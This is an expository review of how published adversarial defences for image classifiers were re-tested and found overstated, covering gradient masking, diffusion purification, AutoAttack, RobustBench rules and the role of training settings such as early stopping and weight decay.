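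Two networks with the same design can differ a great deal internally if they start from different random weights, so adversarial examples made on one often fail on the other. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the defences' original tests left out an attacker who can submit images to the defended model and learn from its answers. Such an attacker doesn't need gradients, so masking the model's gradients offers little protection.

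Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's scores as they moved an image in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the colour range. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, which explained why PGD had failed. A gradient on one flat stretch does not indicate what happens several jumps away, and a budget of 8/255 is more than thirty times the largest distance plotted.

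So they averaged. At each step they shifted the image at random 20,000 times, with shifts about as large as the budget, and combined the gradients from all the shifted copies:

$$g(x)\;\propto\;\sum_{j=1}^{20{,}000}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),\,y\big),\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad \sigma=8/255.$$

The average smooths out the jumps and leaves a direction that holds over the whole region the attacker may use. After 100 steps, this attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 0.16%.

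Adversarial training gives a standard network about 46% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.16% for the network with k-Winners-Take-All. Adding the defence removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, because the masked gradients also weakened the attack used in training.

The attack needs about two million gradient computations per image. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had already answered the objection a defender might raise, that this is excessive. They argued that if two defences are equally easy to break, but breaking one takes ten seconds and the other takes one, the slower one is no more robust. That seems right under white-box rules. The amount of computation does make it easier to see how a team with modest computing resources could miss the attack, although averaging gradients was not new by then.

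### How the attackers chose their targets

One successful attack refutes a defence's claim of robustness, no matter how the attacker chose the defence. But estimating how often published defences fail requires a representative sample, so thirteen failures among thirteen hand-picked defences don't imply a 100% failure rate for published defences in general.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed peer review at one of the three conferences and that clearly illustrated some idea. Where two defences shared an idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. They write that they report on every defence they initially selected and did not "cherry-pick" according to the results, though they may still have picked defences that looked breakable from the start. The thirteen cases show that a defence's reported score could be wrong even after peer review and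 an adaptive attack by its own designers, but they do not show how widespread the problem is.

The 2018 study is better on this point because it covered every paper at one conference that met a stated rule. If we treat its nine papers as a random sample of similar work, seven failures out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 40%, which would still be bad, and 97%.

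The error over stochastic activation pruning also makes it reasonable to ask whether the attackers got their facts right. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. I would give this more weight than the statement on selection, because the developers had the most reason to object and could check the attacks themselves.

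### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences obstruct attackers in the same ways on a larger scale. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, relies on a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images by removing noise a little at a time. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's change, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This process is random and very long.

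Averaging deals with the purifier's randomness. Its many steps are harder to handle, because the usual way of computing a gradient stores every step and runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used an approximate gradient and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023) observed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the developers of most other purifiers treated BPDA as the strongest available attack.

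BPDA, the technique that broke the defences of 2018, had thus become a weak standard test for their successors. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that DiffPure kept 86% accuracy under BPDA but only 42% under an attack with exact gradients. Dhillon and Carlini had warned in their 2020 correction that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless applied very carefully.

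Exact gradients fit in memory if the attacker saves only the intermediate images and recomputes each step during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the running time. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this method in *ADBM*, with many attack steps and heavy gradient averaging, and lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%.

Later tests give different figures, partly because a random defence can label the same image differently each time. Suppose a purified image gets the wrong label one time in five. A test that purifies it once will count it as correct 80% of the time. A test that requires ten correct labels out of ten will count it as correct about 11% of the time, and one that takes a majority of ten, about 97%. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single purification understates the danger from attackers who can submit the same image repeatedly.

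In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in the gradient code of all the earlier attacks they examined. They repaired the faults and measured DiffPure under several of these rules.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Gradient | Counted as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | approximate | one purification | 70.64% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | one purification | 48.05% |
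| Du and colleagues | exact | average of 50 purifications | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | all ten | 17.19% |

The tests used different samples of a few hundred images and not always the same classifier, so differences of a few points mean little. But the original score was more than 20 points too high even under the lenient rule that Nie and colleagues used. The 17.19% is a fair figure for a system that lets attackers retry, but much of the drop comes from the stricter rule. DiffPure seems to have some real robustness, perhaps around 40% if it takes a vote, which is about what adversarial training achieved in 2017.

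Other purifiers fared worse. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy. Its defence starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process, so an attacker needs second derivatives to compute a gradient, and standard software switches these off by default. When Kassis and colleagues switched them on, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% when every one of 128 purifications had to be correct.

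Hill, who co-wrote the 2026 re-test, had earlier helped develop a purifier that makes an image more plausible over 1,500 small steps. Its reported accuracy under BPDA was 54.90%. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother internal functions. Its accuracy under BPDA was similar, at 49.80%, but fell to 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

Attackers can overstate their results here too. Kang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues generated adversarial examples with that attack and checked them over 50 purifications, the defence's accuracy was 61.57%. Anyone who stops an attack the first time a random purification fails will count some successes that happened by chance.

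Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which reduced DiffPure's CIFAR-10 score to about 3% even under a majority vote. But the attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 rule, so the result doesn't show whether DiffPure's original score was correct. *TARO* (2026) reports that its newer purifier remains substantially more robust under this attack, while two standard purifiers drop to 0%. The TARO results come from the developers' own tests, as did DiffPure's 70.64%.

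### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to need neither adversarial training nor a slow purifier. They gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and took predictions from many of its layers as well as the last. They combined the predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales them and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that no single layer can decide the result. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

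The defence had been tested with AutoAttack, and a second test was also encouraging. When a plain grey image was altered, with no limit on the size of the changes, until the model classified it as a particular class, the result looked like that class to a person. Models with masked gradients usually produce meaningless static in this test.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first version of their paper, by four of the eventual seven authors, put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce this result and could not. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, shows that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit in each round from the previous round's output instead of from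 the original image. The change had reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and about 31/255 after four, and it could go as high as 160/255. The first version's results therefore did not refute the defence's claimed robustness. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly.

The corrected version adds results from a second team that had been attacking the defence independently. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its developers' public code, which gave somewhat lower scores than the paper had reported. They then attacked 100 test images from each collection.

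| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Second team's attack | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both teams' attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

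The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average when computing the attack, which suggests that CrossMax was mainly hiding the gradient. None of these steps was new. This time Zhang and colleagues also saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program, a precaution that would have caught the first error.

Fort's objection invalidates the near-zero figure, and the defence keeps a little robustness. Fort also argues that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak demonstration model, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under a correctly limited attack. Outsiders could not easily check this because the defence's developers had not released their larger models. A figure a little above 20% is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper, and it comes from one of the defence's developers.

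Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. If an alteration really makes a house look like a road, it seems unfair to count the model's answer as an error.

Two pictures and a short list of options are weak evidence, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their alterations resembled the new class. Changes in meaning could explain the fall from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 only if they affected about half of all the test pictures, within a budget that researchers chose to prevent such changes. This is hard to reconcile with the adversarially trained models that still classify around 70% of CIFAR-10 correctly under attack at the same budget.

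## One standard attack applied to many defences

Attacking other people's defences by hand is slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that re-tested the ICLR defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Croce and colleagues report more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, too many for a few specialists to check. The people who build each defence therefore have to do most of the testing. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues tried to improve this testing with guidelines, and a year later Croce and Hein tried to automate good testing.

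### Guidelines and warning signs

Carlini and colleagues advised developers to state a precise threat model, design an attack for their own defence, and release their code and trained models. They also recommended some quick checks on the attack. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it strengthens the attack, the original attack stopped too early. With a very large perturbation budget, the model's accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

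Another recommendation is to count the model as failing on an image if any of the attacks fools it. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 30 and another on images 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, so a developer who reports the lowest accuracy under any single attack will report 70%. But an attacker can pick whichever attack works on each image, so the correct figure is 50%.

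Athalye and colleagues had already listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients in 2018.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Extra steps should help the attacker |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | Such an attacker could swap in a different picture |
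| Random changes find adversarial examples that the attack missed | A search guided by gradients should beat chance |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did |

In each case, an attacker with more information, time or freedom does no better than one with less, which is good evidence that the attack is failing. The absence of all five signs is much weaker evidence that the attack works, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might miss some cases. Other researchers treated the absence of these signs as proof that their evaluations were sound anyway. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so.

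They then gave a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network that learns during training how much noise to use. The defence had shown none of the five signs in its developers' tests. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without it on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. The plain network kept 50.94% accuracy, and one with noise kept 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, about six points below the plain network's. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen versions they tried, across two types of network and two budgets.

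The checks probably don't detect the noise because it weakens the attack without stopping it. Many steps still work better than one, and larger budgets still help, but the attack makes less progress than it should. This example shows that a developer can pass every check and still publish a score more than ten points too high, but one defence isn't enough to estimate how often the checklist fails.

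Carlini and colleagues had already called their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and pointed out that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not satisfy every item. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works reliably without being retuned for each defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

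### How AutoAttack chooses its steps

Ordinary PGD requires a choice of step size, and a bad choice can make the attack much weaker. Croce and Hein varied only the step size in attacks on one CIFAR-10 model. The model's accuracy was 65.4% with steps a tenth of the perturbation budget and 42.2% with steps twice the budget. On most other models, though, steps that long made the attack weaker than shorter ones did, so no fixed size suits every defence.

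Their variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts the size as it goes. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255 a single step can therefore carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. To stop the search from lurching about, each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from xᵗ, the next point is

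$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t}+0.75\,(z-x^{t})+0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big).$$

At set checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve its step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of two things has happened since the last checkpoint:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved, and the attack did not halve the step size last time.

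Whenever the attack halves its step size, it restarts from the most damaging image it has found. Suppose that only 15 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. This is below the threshold of 16.5, so the attack cuts its step size from 16/255 to 8/255 and returns to the most damaging image.

Long steps explore the whole permitted region, and short ones refine the best candidate. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so an attack with more steps also explores for longer. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 49 models, using the cross-entropy loss throughout. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy the most on 36 of them. The best version of ordinary PGD varied from model to model, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose.

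### A loss that ignores scaling

A better step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero. As the experiment with divided logits showed, a model can defeat a cross-entropy attack simply by having very large outputs. Croce and Hein therefore designed another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write z_y for the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. Then

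$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the margin loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. Any positive multiplier cancels in the same way, as does any number added to every logit. The formula also has no exponentials, so it avoids the tiny probabilities that a computer rounds to zero.

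Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only if the model is wrong, so an image the model gets right never scores higher than one it gets wrong, as can happen with cross-entropy. DLR doesn't help when the logits themselves change abruptly with small changes to the input, as they do with k-Winners-Take-All.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. It tries to push each image into one wrong class at a time, covering the nine that the model scores highest, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On 35 of the 36 models for colour photographs, targeting a single class at a time worked better than accepting any wrong class.

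### Why there are four attacks

Two of the suite's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, with up to 5,000 tries per image.

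AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, which is the per-image scoring that Carlini and colleagues recommended.

The results for five CIFAR-10 models show why one attack would not be enough. Carmon, Pang, Chan and Qin each developed one of the models with colleagues, and the fifth uses k-Winners-Take-All. The figures are the percentages of images that each model still classifies correctly.

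| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Qin | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

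The three attacks that use gradients give similar results on the first two models, and running all four attacks adds almost nothing. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly. The cross-entropy attack rarely succeeds against Pang's model, while DLR succeeds every time. FAB finds no adversarial examples for k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack does best. DLR was the most dependable of the four. Across all 49 models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

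### The re-test of published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers without adapting it to any of them. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same image. Under the full AutoAttack suite, 48 of the 49 had lower accuracy than their developers had published.

| Change from the published score | Models |
|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1 |
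| Lower by less than 5 points | 27 |
| Lower by 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Lower by 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Lower by more than 30 points | 8 |

The one exception was the model by Qin and colleagues, which differed by only 0.03 points. Its developers had tested it with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

These results give some indication of how large the error from weak attacks usually is. Nearly all the published scores were too high. The median fall was about four points, which matters when papers compete over one or two but would not turn a good defence into a bad one. Thirteen models, about a quarter, lost more than ten points, and some of these defences proved close to worthless.

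Those large errors also distorted the ranking. The highest published score among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 was 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% it measured for a model trained with the method Mądry and colleagues had introduced in 2017. Two of the thirteen worst cases, including this one, came from papers ICLR had rejected. The other eleven came from eight papers that leading conferences had accepted.

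The sample is much broader than the thirteen hand-picked defences of the same year, but it isn't random. Croce and Hein used models that were public, that developers sent them, or that they could retrain from released code. Several developers did not reply or could not provide a model. If developers who share their work tend to test it more carefully, the true proportion of badly inflated scores was higher than a quarter.

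Some evaluations that produced inflated scores were done before AutoAttack existed, so they were not necessarily careless. For the CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 66.9%, the older tools would hardly have helped reveal the problem. On a sample of 1,000 images, PGD with the ordinary margin loss reduced accuracy only to 61.6%, even with the best of three step sizes. PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 39.7%.

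Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD in three tests and used the ordinary attack in the other six. Every score fell, seven of them by more than ten points. They concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomised defences too, which later proved too optimistic.

### The rules of RobustBench

Earlier attempts at a common test had problems. DEEPSEC, for example, averaged a defence's results over several attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever worked best. RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard and added rules about what the test could measure.

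The organisers run the test themselves. Each leaderboard has a fixed threat model. One CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the change to each colour value to 8/255, and another limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 0.5. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers may keep private. They can temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the entry as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the model.

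Three kinds of model are not eligible:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, such as those that round their inputs. Attacks that follow gradients cannot work on them, and attacks without gradients tend to be weaker. BPDA can get around the rounding, but an attacker has to fit it to each defence.
- **Models with random components.** The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Averaging gradients often helps the attacker, but not always enough.
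- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing a gradient through the whole process is very difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need a loss made for the particular defence.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds, unless they come with proofs, often hamper the attack without making the model much more robust.

AutoAttack may still overestimate the robustness of some eligible models, so the software checks for one of the five warning signs and raises a flag if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. The check originated with k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack had reduced that model's accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, and much of that drop came from Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

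The RobustBench leaderboard also has a column for the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced. Outsiders can submit results from attacks they designed for a particular model, so the leaderboard is not a purely automatic test.

### A minimum test

Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they attacked. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test for any new defense" and denied that it was the ultimate attack.

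Both teams tested k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them back in. They did not always use the same networks or images, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% and 52.4% | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% | 15% |
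| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |

AutoAttack was enough to refute all the published scores. It also did better than the tailored attack in the last row, which shows that experts don't always find the strongest attack. But only the tailored attack showed that k-Winners-Take-All had essentially no robustness.

How well AutoAttack estimates robustness depends mostly on the kind of defence. Its estimates for ordinary adversarially trained models are hard to improve. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, its three leading CIFAR-10 models had also faced an additional attack, which lowered their scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. But AutoAttack was far less effective than tailored attacks against "Ensemble everything everywhere", and Zhang and colleagues concluded that running a standard tool was not enough.

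Running the same attack for longer can also change the results. The 2024 paper *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* describes a longer version of AutoAttack, with 200 steps instead of 100 and ten random starts instead of one. Most of the defences in the paper lost very little under the longer version, but SODEF lost about nine points.

A test meant as a minimum can easily become the only one researchers run. *MixedNUTS* (2024) notes that people often trust models evaluated with AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. *MixedNUTS* used AutoAttack as its inventors intended, as a main test that was then strengthened for the paper's own defence. Tailoring an attack in this way takes skill and time, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can do it instead.

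### What the exclusions keep out

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show what could happen without RobustBench's rules. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only this front end, using a very small learning rate and no more than one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the image and contained none of the components that usually make gradients unreliable, yet the combined model resisted nearly every gradient-based attack.

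An attacker who knows about the front end can ignore it. Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and fed them to the whole model. They also built a randomised version, which picks one of three such models at random for each answer. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, for classifiers that already had some adversarial training at a smaller budget.

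| | Single model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Attack that ignores the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench that Boytsov and colleagues used for comparison scored 71.1%. The randomised model, whose true robust accuracy is at most about 18%, would have beaten it by almost 20 points. Randomness defeats Square Attack because the attack compares two answers to decide whether to keep each change, and those answers may come from different models.

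The single model is a harder case for RobustBench, because it is deterministic and seems to satisfy all three rules. AutoAttack would put its robust accuracy at 41.0%, about 26 points too high. But Square Attack lowers its accuracy by 51 points after the other attacks, so RobustBench would flag it. This supports both the exclusion of random models and the decision to watch for black-box attacks that do too well.

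These safeguards work only if people notice them. When someone runs AutoAttack on a randomised defence outside the leaderboard, the software prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. It also suggests its version for random models, but that version leaves out Square Attack and relies on gradients alone. Boytsov and colleagues found, however, that AutoAttack worked well on random mixtures of ordinary adversarially trained models, so the danger comes from combining randomness with masked gradients.

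Croce and colleagues concede that the exclusions have a drawback. Randomness can make a model more robust, and some methods of proving robustness depend on it. DiffPure and "Ensemble everything everywhere" both use randomness, so the leaderboard excludes them. The best entries that Croce and colleagues recorded were all variants of adversarial training, but so many rival methods cannot enter that this is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it appears. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the separate concern that results at the benchmark's perturbation budget may not carry over to realistic conditions.

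### Defences that suit the test

Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed attack, so choosing the model with the best score can favour models that evade AutoAttack without being robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they launched RobustBench, and invited outside attacks partly to limit it.

The clearest case on the leaderboard is MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. In April 2026, RobustBench listed it as an addition to the top CIFAR-10 model, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard had a similar pairing.

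| | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original model | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, original model | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Measured with AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse improved both models by about two points, which would have put it first on both leaderboards. Auto-PGD with BPDA removed the whole gain, leaving it second on each. Nothing here suggests that the developers meant to fool the test, and a small change to a network can weaken an attack by accident.

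RobustBench's ranking ended up correct because someone ran an attack suited to the defence, but the site doesn't require such an attack for every entry. RobustML, an older website, relied entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders, and Croce and colleagues found that too few people submitted them.

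## Controlled comparisons and the leaderboard record

A sound attack measures how robust a model is, but not what made it robust. Suppose a paper presents a model trained with a new loss function that scores five points higher than an earlier model under AutoAttack, but the new model is also larger and was trained for longer on more images. The gain may be real even if the loss function contributed nothing to it. Isolating the loss function's effect requires changing one thing at a time. Researchers who ran such comparisons from 2020 onwards traced much of the field's measured progress to factors other than the defences the papers advertised.

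### The record since 2018

The table traces the best score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255. Each model appears under its lead developer's name and the year of its paper.

| Year | Best model so far | Robust accuracy | Images added to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | real |
| 2020 | Gowal | 65.87% | real |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | real |
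| 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The record rose by almost 30 points in six years and then stopped rising. The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 dated from 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model newer than 2024 anywhere on RobustBench in July 2026.

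The leaderboard may have stalled partly because fewer people submit models. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. That result would have taken first place, but the leaderboard does not list their model.

Every record since 2019 has relied on more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Without added images of any kind, the best entry reached only 58.09%, in 2024. The leaderboard's extra-data column makes this hard to see because it counts only real images. A copy of the leaderboard that Carlini used around early 2024 as a test question for language models lists a model trained on 100 million synthetic images as having no extra data.

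### Early stopping

The remaining gain of about 14 points came without added images, and much of it has a more ordinary explanation than better methods.

Developers usually train a model for as many epochs, or passes over the training images, as they can, because longer training seldom reduces ordinary accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that it does reduce robust accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model reached 56.8% accuracy against ten steps of PGD shortly after epoch 100, when they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although the model kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, further training lowered a published model's robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

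This undermined a well-known comparison. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, balances classifying the original image correctly against giving similar outputs for the original and altered versions. Its developers reported 56.6% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, and researchers generally saw this as a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. But their code stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and her co-authors let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack. The original comparison was between a TRADES model near its peak and a plain model trained long past its peak.

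Rice and her co-authors chose the stopping point by looking at the test images, which can inflate a score. To check this, they held back 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop training a smaller network. Its robust accuracy was 53.1% instead of 53.3%, so the effect was small. Later AutoAttack results were similar, with RobustBench listing their early-stopped model at 53.42% and TRADES at 53.08%, though their network was the larger of the two.

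They also wrote that early stopping could match "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. They tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as blanking out part of each image or blending pairs of images. None clearly beat early stopping except adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the smaller network's best score from 53.3% to 59.8%.

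### Settings that nobody compared

Even without early stopping, plain adversarial training scored much higher in the 2020 experiments than it had for Mądry and colleagues, and the reason was still unclear. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used in 21 published methods and found little agreement. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs.

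The setting that mattered most was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The 21 methods used three different values, the largest five times the smallest. Pang and colleagues varied it while keeping the network, the training length and the test the same. These are their AutoAttack results at 8/255 for the two middle and upper values:

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
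|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES scores about two points higher than plain training at both weight decay values in the table, and raising the weight decay adds about three points to each method. Plain training with the higher value therefore beats TRADES with the lower one. Rice's team had used the higher value for plain training, while the TRADES paper had used the lower one. At 0.0001, the lowest of the three values, plain training scored only 46.43%.

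The comparison also suggests that the stronger reading of the early-stopping result goes too far, because TRADES does seem to help. The gap is only two points, though, and the tables give no margins of error, so this finding needs some caution. A paper that compared a new method with another paper's published score could easily report a gain of this size, or miss one, because of a setting that neither paper discussed.

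Developers were unlikely to notice the problem from ordinary accuracy. It stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% for plain training across all three values of weight decay, while robust accuracy varied by almost six points.

A weak test could also hide a loss of robustness caused by a training choice. One popular trick stops the training attack after fewer steps. On a small network, one version of it raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD barely changed, from 53.6% to 53.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

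Pang and colleagues responded by publishing a standard recipe, and retraining TRADES with better settings beat the models that had previously ranked highest under AutoAttack in the same conditions. Later work has copied the approach. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) tests a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, using a shared benchmark protocol that fixes the network, the number of epochs and the attacks. Its method averages 50.45% under AutoAttack over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. That is 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method, a difference too small to be meaningful under the mismatched settings of 2020.

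### What the points came from

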